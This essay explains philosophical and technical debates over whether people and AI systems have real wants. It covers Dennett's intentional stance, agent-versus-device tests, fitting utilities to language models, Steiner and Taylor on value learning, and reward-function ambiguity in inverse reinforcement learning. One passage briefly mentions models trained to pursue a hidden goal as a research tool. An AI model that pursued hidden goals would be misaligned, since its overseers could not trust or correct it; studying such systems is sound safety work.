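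Dennett allows that two rival schemes may predict a person about equally well, and better than any others, and that there is then no further fact about which one gives the person's real desires. Suppose one friend models the person in the kitchen as wanting crisps and feeling guilty about it, and another models them as wanting to eat well and giving way when tired. If both friends predict the snacks, the shopping, the excuses and the new year's resolutions equally well, Dennett's view implies that neither has missed a fact about what the person wants. A realist would say that one of them may still be wrong.

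Dennett thinks such ties hardly matter in practice for creatures as complicated as people. He borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both make sense. But a longer message helps only because each new line might contradict a wrong deciphering. More evenings like those in the kitchen would fit both a want for crisps and a want for the apple combined with reliable mistakes.

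### Look-up tables, puppets and inner causes

Also in 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation as well as a person can. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine searches the list for one that begins with the words typed so far, and prints the next line. According to Block, it has the intelligence of a toaster, and all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. Yet it could talk persuasively about wanting a holiday, and an observer could usefully predict its next remark by assuming that it wants one.

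One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. With only 20 sensible things to say at each turn, a 30-turn conversation has 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible courses. Dennett uses this kind of growth to argue that, because a real agent's brain is finite and fast, some compact and flexible organisation must be producing its behaviour. That is a good reason to treat rich behaviour as evidence of rich internal organisation. But this doesn't justify using the criterion as a definition, because a definition must also be right about machines that are merely possible. Anyone who defends the definition must accept that Block's machine, if it existed, would want its holiday.

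Christopher Peacocke's example, from 1983, is a body that looks human but has a radio link where its brain should be. A computer far away works out what an ordinary person would do and sends the movements. The body's behaviour fits the intentional stance perfectly, and yet it seems wrong to say that the body wants anything. Here the interpretationist has a better reply, which is that the observer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Whatever has the desires includes the computer, and an observer could find this out by blocking the signal. There are ordinary versions of the mistake. A man who buys crisps while his partner gives him instructions over the phone behaves like someone who wants crisps, but the want that explains his shopping is hers. (If the distant computer is itself a giant look-up table, the reply only leads back to Block.)

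Realists also object, more generally, that desires are supposed to *cause* behaviour, and a pattern in behaviour can't cause the behaviour that makes it up. Dennett answers by separating two claims. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces that pattern, with a separate inner state for each belief. He expects some version of the second claim to prove true, mainly because nobody had imagined a plausible alternative to a language-like code in the head. That argument has weakened since 1981. Trained neural networks now handle open-ended conversation although nobody built sentences into them, and it is unclear how language-like their inner workings are.

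Dennett also reverses the realist's order of investigation. An observer first finds something on which the stance works, and only then tries to interpret some of its inner states as representations. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft about language models, takes a similar approach by listing conditions that an inner state must meet to count as a belief, including that the state typically helps to generate the system's output. Starting with behaviour seems right as a method, since otherwise nobody would know which inner states to call desires. But a realist can accept this method and still hold that the inner state, once found, is the desire.

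### Trading beliefs against desires

As with Sam and the wasabi, the same choice can fit different pairs of belief and desire. The person who takes the crisps might want an apple and believe the packet contains dried apple. Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so an interpreter needs some standard for what a reasonable agent would think.

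Donald Davidson and David Lewis built such standards into their accounts of interpretation. Davidson's interpreter follows a principle of charity, which means assuming that people are mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He required that Karl's beliefs and desires make his behaviour reasonable, and that Karl ought to have them, given the life he has led. Someone who has opened a hundred packets of crisps ought not to believe that crisps contain apple, so this second requirement rules out the odd interpretation, as does Dennett's rule about relevant truths.

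These principles deal well with odd beliefs about packets. They help less when both interpretations are ordinary, because wanting crisps is reasonable and so is wanting to eat better and sometimes failing. The three philosophers respond differently to any ties that remain. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures with different numbers. Lewis thought that if the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, this would prove that some principle was missing. Dennett accepts the tie. Davidson's comparison is the hardest to apply for someone who has to act on the interpretation, because the choice between interpretations of the person in the kitchen can change what to buy, whereas the choice of temperature scale never changes whether to turn on the heating.

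### Agents and devices: a formal test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. Their observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and compares two families of explanation. A *device* maps its inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually, but not always, takes a best step towards it. Let *D* be the average probability that a device would have produced the observed behaviour, taken over all the devices the observer considers, and let *A* be the same average for agents. If the observer thinks the two families equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

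$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. There were only four kinds of agent, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents could make errors, and the calculation averaged over all error rates.

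The scores below are negative logarithms of *D* and *A*, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
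| Headed for magenta, then went to green; goal may change | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path; goal must stay fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The magenta path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the simple-device explanation. The slow trip to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of a goal, despite its 30 wasted steps, because a simple device would almost never reach the balloon. Whether the path that changes direction looks like an agent's depends entirely on whether the observer allows that agents can change their minds.

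The observer can compare only the explanations it started with, as the random walk shows. The test gives the walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but a model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than either family. A high probability of agency may likewise just mean that the device models were poor.

The same formulas produce an exact tie when applied to ten evenings in the kitchen. Treat the person as a device with one situation and an unknown chance of taking crisps. Averaged over every possible chance, the probability of a particular sequence of eight crisps and two apples is

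$$\frac{8!\,2!}{11!} = \frac{1}{495}$$

An agent that wants crisps and errs at an unknown rate between 0 and 1 also produces the sequence with probability 1/495, and so does an agent that wants the apple. The observer's odds therefore stay even between device and agent, and between the two snacks. On the grid, a goal gets its higher probability because it predicts different moves in different places. In the kitchen, a goal predicts the same move every time unless someone swaps the two foods.

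Orseau and colleagues also describe an idealised version in which the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe, and halves a device's starting weight for each extra bit in its program, which favours simple descriptions. One of their examples is the neural network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so the test favours treating it as an agent. Block's look-up table would presumably count as an agent for the same reason. This is faithful to Dennett's view, so critics who find the table a good counterexample to that view will object to the test as well.

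Unlimited computing power creates a difficulty, because the observer can then redescribe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out what an agent with that goal would do. The extra program has a fixed length, which limits how much better the agent description can do than the device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But how heavily to penalise them depends on the observer's own resources, so, much as with the Martians, an observer that can compute more gains less from talking about goals.

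### Agency relative to a frame

The score from the later paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, described in the first section, compares a goal model with random choice rather than with a device, so a triangle that reliably runs in circles can score well for the goal of doing so. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed a causal test, in which an agent is something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The triangle fails this test if it would keep circling whatever its movements achieved.

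Kenton and colleagues note that their answer depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this to agency in general. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice, and they call the whole set of choices a reference frame.

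The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on the observer, as in Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be counted as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The agent's goal is even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that values every outcome at zero fits any behaviour, since it makes no action worse than another. Whether an agent is adaptive also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different answers to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

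Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show fairly convincingly that an observer has to make these choices. They also say the choices are arbitrary, which is less clear. Speed is relative to a frame too, but once the frame is fixed, a train has a definite speed, and some frames are far more useful than others. They themselves mention that observers could select frames by their predictive power, which is close to what Dennett proposed.

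### Wants attributed to language models

Researchers now apply these ideas to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected models' choices across many scenarios and asked whether a single utility function could account for them. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

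$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal bell curve. If a model picks A 80 per cent of the time, the fraction in brackets must equal about 0.84. The fitted utilities agreed more closely with the choices of larger models, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports in a study that builds on the method. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they become more capable, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

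A good fit shows that the answers are orderly, which they needn't have been, but preferences aren't the only possible source of that order. A model trained on human writing may reproduce the ordering that people's opinions already have. A forced-choice question also gets an answer when the model has no preference, and if the wording tips that answer the same way every time, the fitted function will contain a utility gap that reflects the wording. By Dennett's standard, the important test is whether the utilities also predict what the model does during a task, when nobody has asked it to compare outcomes.

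Cook, Modig and colleagues take the opposite view in *What Do LLMs Want?*, writing that language models "don't actually want anything" because they aren't sentient, and that training has only given them tendencies similar to preferences. They assume that wanting requires sentience, which interpretationists deny. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on the interpretationist view very simple creatures can have desires, and that having them doesn't imply consciousness. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view ascribes too many mental states to AI systems.

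Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the generous view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* In a comment on an essay by pauldfr, Goldstein explains the view by comparing desires to tectonic plates. He argues that plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them, which it does if and only if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Nobody calls tectonic plates "as if" objects, and Goldstein sees no more reason to call a language model's desires that. pauldfr replied that geologists infer plates as causes of earthquakes, and was unsure whether the same inference works for desires when the theory leaves out inner representations. This reply repeats the realist's demand for inner causes, which the analogy alone doesn't meet.

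Goldstein also thinks that many researchers attribute wants to the wrong thing. A single language model can take on different characters in different conversations, and he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise ties the agent to a conversation's thread of memory, but speaks of "quasi-desires" to leave open whether they are genuine. This choice of agent affects any attempt to fit one utility function to a whole model. If half of the conversations always favour A and half always favour B, the pooled data look like indifference, even though none of the conversations is indifferent.

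How well the stance works on language models is an empirical question, and opinions are mixed. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) calls it the best available tool for explaining what these models do, because their answers closely resemble people's and knowing about their hardware doesn't help anyone talk to them. One commenter objected that models still made strange mistakes where the stance failed. Another pointed out that people already use one version of the stance for thermostats and another for humans, so applying "the" stance to a language model predicts little until someone works out which version suits it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for desires.

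### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised an objection that applies even where the intentional stance works very well. Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on the claim that a system will do something it has never done before because it is pursuing a goal. But if having a goal only means that the stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, then the evidence for the goal comes entirely from situations in which nothing disastrous happened. Shah thinks the stance by itself gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold in a situation unlike all of these.

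A defender of the intentional stance can reply that a good interpretation has to predict behaviour in new situations, not just old ones. Attributing a goal then includes a claim about future behaviour, but an observer still can't tell which systems will bear that claim out. Two interpretations can fit everything a system has done and imply different predictions about what it will do next, as Steiner's example of a thermostat with blocked vents illustrates. To choose between them, an observer needs other evidence, such as how the system works inside, how its makers trained it, or how similar systems behaved when their circumstances changed. Researchers can check such evidence most directly on systems they have trained to pursue a hidden goal, because they already know what the goal is.

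## The argument that people have no single true want

Nobody has an answer key of that kind for people. Charlie Steiner, who has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, argued in *Humans aren't agents* (2019) that none exists. He was criticizing the plan of telling a computer to assume that people are agents and to infer their values from what they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which an AI learns a utility function that captures what people care about and then pursues it more capably than people could. The plan depends on people having such a function.

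### From the thermostat to the person

Steiner starts with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output that turns on the furnace. An observer can predict it fairly well by saying that it wants the house to be at the set point. If someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about them and carries on as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at the set point. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of the two it wanted all along, because an observer who knows every physical fact about the thermostat has nothing left to find out. On this view, people keep asking only because they confuse properties of their models with properties of objects.

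The observer can always revise the description to work in more environments, but each revision makes it more concrete and less like a want. Eventually the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. At that point the observer might as well describe the thermostat using physics instead of wants. Steiner then makes the same argument about himself.

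| Circumstances | Description that predicts the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Thermostat with open vents | It wants the whole house at the set point |
| Thermostat with the upstairs vents blocked | It wants the downstairs at the set point |
| Thermostat in a much wider range of conditions | It raises its output when one voltage is below another |
| Person in the environment of early humans | They want fresh fruit and vegetables |
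| Person with Doritos to hand | They want things that taste good |
| Person with heroin in the brain | Anatomy and chemistry predict that they will seek more |

In Steiner's view, the fruit model failed with Doritos because the environment had moved outside the range in which the model worked. The failure doesn't show that the person really wanted flavour from the start. He concludes that there is "no One True level of idealization", so the instruction to assume agency and infer the values doesn't determine an answer. An AI will have to learn a certain sort of story about people, with beliefs and desires in it, and may have to learn from people which stories they tell about each other.

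In a later post, *The AI is the model*, Steiner applies this to an AI whose best predictive model of the world doesn't resemble the way people ordinarily talk. If he wants to go to the gym, the AI should look at the atoms and see "Charlie wants to go to the gym", but what he wants isn't any specific state in the AI's own model. Steiner made the point again in a December 2022 post, urging alignment researchers to talk less about "the human's utility function".

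Steiner is right that an instruction to assume agency is incomplete, since opposite wants fitted the same choices in the kitchen example. His examples give less support to his stronger claim, that no fact about the person would complete it. "Wants tasty food" predicts both the fruit and the Doritos, while "wants fruit and vegetables" predicts only the fruit. A realist can therefore say that an observer should prefer the want that covers the most circumstances, stopping at the broadest description that is still recognisably a want. The heroin case is meant to block this reply, because a model that covers heroin is no longer stated in terms of wants. But heroin acts on the brain directly, so it arguably changes the agent rather than the agent's surroundings. If so, the person's behaviour after taking it is weak evidence of what they wanted before.

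But the realist's rule that the broadest want is the real one implies that the person in the kitchen really wants tasty food, and that their wish to eat better is an oddity for the observer to explain. Hardly anyone who asks for help with their diet would accept that. Steiner is therefore right that predictive reach alone doesn't justify treating one level of description as the true one.

Another way to resist Steiner's argument is to name a physical basis for desire. Schroeder's learning-based theory does this, so it offers the sort of function from brain to wants that Steiner denies exists. Steiner would presumably answer that choosing this function over its rivals is a decision about what the word "want" should mean.

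It is also unclear whether wants are special. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends the view that agency is relative to the observer, and Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that whether anything is anything is relative in the same way. If so, the concept of a want is no worse off than the concept of a chair, which people use without difficulty. But people seldom have to decide whether something is a chair in borderline cases, while the person in the kitchen is a borderline case most evenings.

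### Taylor's reply: someone wants the AI

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made the most sustained criticism in the comments. She pointed out that anyone building an AI wants something from it, and probably also wants the AI to work out what that is and act on it. Someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to build an AI or to refrain from building one. So any discussion of what sort of AI people *should* build already relies on a notion of wanting.

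She also argued that a model of people as creatures that merely respond to stimuli would not predict that people write books about control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats. More generally, a model of people rich enough to predict that they will build it must represent at least some of them as having aims, including the aims they had in building it.

Steiner gave the extreme case of a microscopic simulation that reproduces everything people do without any reference to aims. Taylor agreed that such a simulation would reproduce itself, given enough computing power. But no human could use physics to predict that humans will invent physics, so human observers have to think in terms of agents. She acknowledged that an AI might not have to.

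Her chess example shows why talking about aims is useful. An observer can be confident that Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen player without being able to predict any of his moves. To get the same forecast by working through the mechanism of Kasparov's thinking, the observer would need to play as well as he does. (Past results would also give the forecast, but that would be statistics and not a model of how he thinks.) By assuming that Kasparov wants to win, the observer can predict the result with little work, much as Dennett's Earthling foresaw the bottle of wine without calculating the journey.

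Like Dennett's stories, the Kasparov example supports attributing wants but doesn't show that any one attribution is the true one. Kasparov may want to win, to keep his reputation, or to see his opponent suffer, and these attributions usually predict the same result.

Steiner answered by separating wanting from what he called "Real Wanting". People want things in the usual sense, meaning that modelling them as having wants helps predict what they do. Real Wanting would require a unique, privileged function from a person's physical state to the things they want. A model detailed enough to reproduce Steiner would reproduce only the fact that he can be modelled as wanting an AI, and he can also be modelled as wanting many other things.

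Taylor put her side in a short dialogue between two speakers, A and B. A says that people don't want things and that it would be bad to make an AI that assumes they do. B asks what "bad" means. A says it means not leading to what the agents involved collectively want. B asks what "want" means, and A has no reply.

In Steiner's rewrite of A's part, A objects to the AI because it would look in people for a privileged want that isn't there. Asked why that would be bad, A appeals to what he ordinarily wants, according to his current model of himself. B then makes the best point in the exchange, suggesting that the AI could find that self-model and use it to locate what A really wants. A admits the AI could do something like this, but the result wouldn't be unique because A uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible.

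A borrows an image from an essay by Scott Alexander, in which several Bay Area train lines run together for a while and later diverge. A says that once they diverge, it doesn't help to ask which train the passenger Really Wanted all along. B says that the passenger eventually takes one of the lines, or programs the choice into the AI, and that this settles what they wanted. A replies that this doesn't help someone who is still choosing.

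A seems right about the trains. B's last suggestion is the simplest form of revealed preference, and it implies that no one can board the wrong train. B's earlier suggestion holds up better than Steiner allows. How a person models themselves is a sensible place for an AI to start, even if it leaves several answers open.

### Four difficulties with ordinary wants

By the end, Taylor agreed that nobody can read a "platonic Want" directly off a person's physical state, at least without much more work in psychology and philosophy, which might, for instance, define a bargain among the person's different wants. She then discussed the difficulties that remain even if everyone gives up on Real Wanting and settles for ordinary wanting.

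People's wants vary over time. Taylor would add a time to the description and have the AI do what the person wants right now. This works for someone who asks for a glass of water. It works less well for the groceries, because at noon the person may want an apple for the evening, but at nine they may want crisps. An AI that shops at noon has to decide whether to buy what the person wants then or what they will want at nine.

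People could also use different models of their own wants. Taylor replied that some of these models are better than others, and that in practice the brain must use some procedure to weight them. If the procedure does nothing important, an algorithm can replace it. If it does something important, perhaps the top priority for value learning is to find out what that is and form a moral opinion about it.

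She was less worried about these models being fallible. To be worth having, an AI has to do much better than well-meaning people would without it, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Those people already get by with fallible ideas of what they want.

Taylor thought the most serious difficulty was that models of wanting apply only within limited domains. A person's idea of what they want may not cover circumstances very unlike the ones they know. It may also use concepts that are missing from a better picture of the world, as when someone who wants a solid oak table learns that matter is mostly empty space. People usually cope with these discoveries, but nobody can fully explain how. Taylor noted that this problem exists apart from value learning, and that solving it would take either direct philosophical progress or a psychological study of how people update their concepts.

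*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an observer can infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. It also argues that representing values as simple utility functions has hidden this. Suppose the person in the kitchen avoids salt because of their blood pressure. An observer who knows the reason can guess what they would think of a salty drink that doesn't exist yet, which no record of their snacking would reveal. A thermostat has no reasons that an observer could extend to the blocked vents. But the remedy helps most when a person's values agree. If someone values both health and pleasure, the observer has grounds to guess that they would want the drink and grounds to guess that they wouldn't.

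### A thermostat with opinions about itself

Another commenter thought the comparison with a thermostat left out what matters most. The commenter quoted an older discussion in which a user called steven0461 said that a robot doesn't care what it "actually wants", but humans care what they want because they have structure that the robot lacks. Wei Dai concluded that our actual values "come from our being philosophers, not our being consequentialists". If so, a good model of someone's desires would also have to include their introspection.

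This is a large difference between the two cases, because the person with the crisps has a view about wanting them, while the thermostat has no view on whether it ought to care about the upstairs. Steiner mostly agreed, but said he would be sure it was the right answer once someone could program it. Introspection is much better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the world. There is also no separate part of the brain that introspects and whose output an AI could simply read. Dividing a mind into parts means making another model of it, which requires more choices from the observer.

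The commenter answered that learning from what people say they would do needn't be much harder than learning from what they do, since both are about equally far from a utility function. Steiner hoped this was right, and thought such learning would take a model of speech and other behaviour together, with some extra parts he didn't yet understand.

### Predicting people without a component for wants

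Taylor had also asked whether someone who modelled a human as a complicated thermostat, perhaps following a flowchart, would ever predict that a human would write a post about humans being complicated thermostats. Steiner said he wasn't sure, if the flowchart was complicated enough to emulate a recurrent neural network. He also described a psychological model in which several parts together play the role that a want plays in an ordinary model, conflicting with or reinforcing each other depending on the context. This model could reproduce what people say about wanting even though no component represented a want. If such a model predicted people well, that would count against the idea that the evidence favours models with an agent-like component for wanting.

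In 2019 this was speculation. Language models can now write a decent essay on whether people are thermostats, and their developers didn't give them a component for wants. Steiner had expected value learning to move in this direction. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* he recalled that researchers had long tried to do image recognition with hand-designed features and parts that people could understand, but eventually succeeded with much bigger models that had far fewer such parts. He suspected that Armstrong's plan for working out human preferences relied too heavily on hand-designed, understandable parts.

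The most direct test so far comes from psychology. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, written as text. The new model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, including models that assign each option an explicit value. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

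So a model can predict many human choices even though nobody wrote a utility function into it. This partly supports Steiner, but it doesn't show that Centaur works without representing wants. A network can learn a representation that its designers never specified, and Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people who want things. Choices are also easier to predict in these experiments than in a kitchen. Participants in such studies usually get instructions, often to earn as many points as they can. Centaur's input includes those instructions, so much of the time it already contains a description of what the participant is trying to do.

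*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a model's reproduction of people's behaviour as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human cognition. It also argues that nobody can interpret a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data. Binz and colleagues assembled Centaur's training data and introduced the benchmark on which it does so well. The criticism affects both sides of the dispute about wants. If good predictions don't show that Centaur thinks as people do, then the lack of a built-in want in Centaur isn't evidence that people lack one.

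*Social agency* gives a psychological account closer to the model Steiner imagined. On this account, someone who plans ahead or weighs up a decision is running through a portfolio of patterns learned from other people, and the mental context of the moment determines which patterns become active. Like any account that does without wants, it then has to explain why it is so easy to tell stories about people as agents, such as "I want to get this job", because those stories also predict what people do. For example, someone who wants the job will probably turn up for the interview.

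Splitting a want into pieces can also leave pieces that have wants of their own. According to shard theory, reinforcement learning leaves a person with many separate drives, or shards, which start as crude habits, such as a baby's habits around drinking juice. In some versions, shards develop into rational agents with their own beliefs and desires, and negotiate with each other. In *ricraz's Shortform*, ricraz complained that this skips the important part, how a set of habits becomes an agent, and repeats the original mystery inside the head. The same complaint applies to Steiner's question. If a juice shard has its own desires, an observer can ask what it really wants, and has gained little by asking about the shard instead of the baby.

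Even a perfect predictor of this sort would not be enough for value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that imitation can at best match what people do, and the reason for learning a utility function is to let an AI do better than that.

### Learning about values that may not exist

People keep discovering things about what they want, which is odd if they have no true wants. They say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they pursued a goal for years before they realised it was only a social script. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take such statements literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap*. They argue that people have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs using reward, the brain's signals of enjoyment or disgust, as evidence.

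In their example, a diner tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that the dish is good. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and the diner feels disgusted and rates the dish lower. Later the diner reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whatever the diner valued, so it is weaker evidence of the diner's values than it seemed, and the diner raises the rating part of the way back.

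Statisticians call this "explaining away", and it is easy to work through for crisps. Suppose the person thinks there is an even chance that they value crisps and, independently, an even chance that they have a hard-wired appetite for salt. Suppose also that either would produce a craving and nothing else would. Then

$$P(\text{values crisps} \mid \text{craving}) = \frac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

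$$P(\text{values crisps} \mid \text{craving and salt appetite}) = 0.5$$

The craving raises the probability from 50 to 67 per cent, and learning about the salt appetite brings it back to 50 but no lower. So someone who decides that a craving is "only the salt" and infers that they don't value crisps has gone beyond the evidence. The calculation also treats the appetite and the value as separate, and one reader of the post asked how anybody knows that a hard-wired reaction isn't itself a value.

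Other readers doubted that the diner learns anything about values. One said that people who try a dish learn what the dish is like, and that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed, as wine does when it matures. Another pointed out that people sometimes say they were wrong about what they cared about, and sometimes say they used to care about something and no longer do. A commenter on the sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggested that we can tell someone's values have changed if two sets of values summarise their rewards at least as compactly as one.

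None of this requires the values to exist. In the discussion of the first post, Wentworth and Lorell's side gave the example of a reasoner whose programmers have fixed its belief that it lives in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, but have connected it to a webcam. It will learn about the "gliders" in its surroundings even though there are none. The sequel compares values to a "squirgle", an invented object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still notice a scratch on the squirgle and correctly predict that the scratch will be there later. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* holds that values are real in this sense, and that people see them through reward as the viewer sees the squirgle through the video. This is close to Dennett's view of desires as real patterns, except that the pattern is in a person's rewards and not in their behaviour. One commenter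 thought the useful fiction was instead the self that supposedly has the values, while the brain is real and uses reward to find more reward.

The screen comparison raises a difficulty that another commenter discussed at length. If half the screen turns blue, a viewer will naturally say that the television is faulty, not that the object it shows has turned blue. Suppose someone who loves singing falls ill and finds it meaningless. The illness may be interfering with their rewards, or what they value may be singing while healthy. If there is no object behind the screen, nothing makes either description the right one, and no further evidence could settle the question. The commenter thought people do disagree in this way, for example over whether they would enter a machine that gave them wonderful experiences of an unreal world.

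The reply in the discussion of the first post was that useful quantities often stay slightly uncertain however much data there is. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities spread. An observer who knew every velocity could still only estimate the temperature, yet temperature is a perfectly good concept. If two people have similar rewards but reach different conclusions about their values, the difference would come from their priors, the assumptions they started from, which their physiology must somehow embody.

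The gas is a weaker parallel than it looks. With 200 velocity readings an observer knows the temperature to within about 10 per cent, and with 20,000 to within about 1 per cent, so in any real gas the remaining uncertainty is negligible. More days of illness would not help an observer choose between the two accounts of the singer, because both fit every day equally well. The point about priors is more helpful. A prior that someone's physiology embodies is a fact about them, and an AI that learned it could work out which account the singer would accept. It would then know what the singer believes about their own values, which is roughly what Steiner's A meant when he appealed to how he was modelling himself.

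## What behaviour reveals about the wants of a rational agent

Steiner's argument drew on the ways people fall short of rationality. Suppose instead that an agent has one fixed reward function, plans ahead correctly and makes only random mistakes, of the kind the noisy-choice rule describes. Suppose too that an observer has watched it for long enough to know its whole policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that counting is enough for this, because the share of occasions on which the agent takes an action approaches the action's true probability. Even this observer can't work out the agent's reward function, because many reward functions fit the policy perfectly, and some of them describe quite different wants.

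### Rescaling

Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem about choices between gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, doesn't abruptly reverse a preference because of a tiny change in the odds, and doesn't change its mind about two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Then it chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function, except that multiplying it by any positive number and adding any constant gives another function that fits them equally well.

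Someone might be indifferent between getting an apple for sure and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of crisps and a 40 per cent chance of nuts. The apple's utility is then 60 per cent of the way from that of nuts to that of crisps on any scale that fits their preferences. Nuts, the apple and crisps could have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, or of 100, 106 and 110. Both scales predict the same choice between any two gambles on these snacks.

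### Potential shaping

Behaviour can reveal much less about an agent's wants when the agent acts in several steps. Suppose someone walks to a junction every day and always turns left, towards a fruit stall, rather than right, towards an empty square. The obvious reward function gives 10 for eating fruit and nothing for anything else. Let the *discount factor*, *g*, be 0.9, meaning that a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of the same reward now. Turning left at the junction is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

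The observer can build a rival reward function by *potential shaping*. They give each place *s* any number they like, its potential Φ(*s*), with zero for the end of the walk. To the reward for each action they then add *g* times the expected potential of the next place, *s′*, and subtract the potential of the present one:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + g\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the observer gives the stall a potential of 10 and everywhere else zero.

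| Step | Fruit model | Left-turn model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 0 |
| Eat fruit at the stall | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Go back to the junction without eating | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Turn left, then eat (discounted total) | 9 | 9 |

The left-turn model describes someone who enjoys turning left and gets nothing from fruit. The penalty for leaving the stall is necessary because without it the person would do best to keep walking back and turning left for ever. In this town, the same behaviour is optimal under both models.

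They agree because the added terms cancel along any path. For a walk through places *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the terms come to

$$[g\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + g[g\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + g^2[g\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

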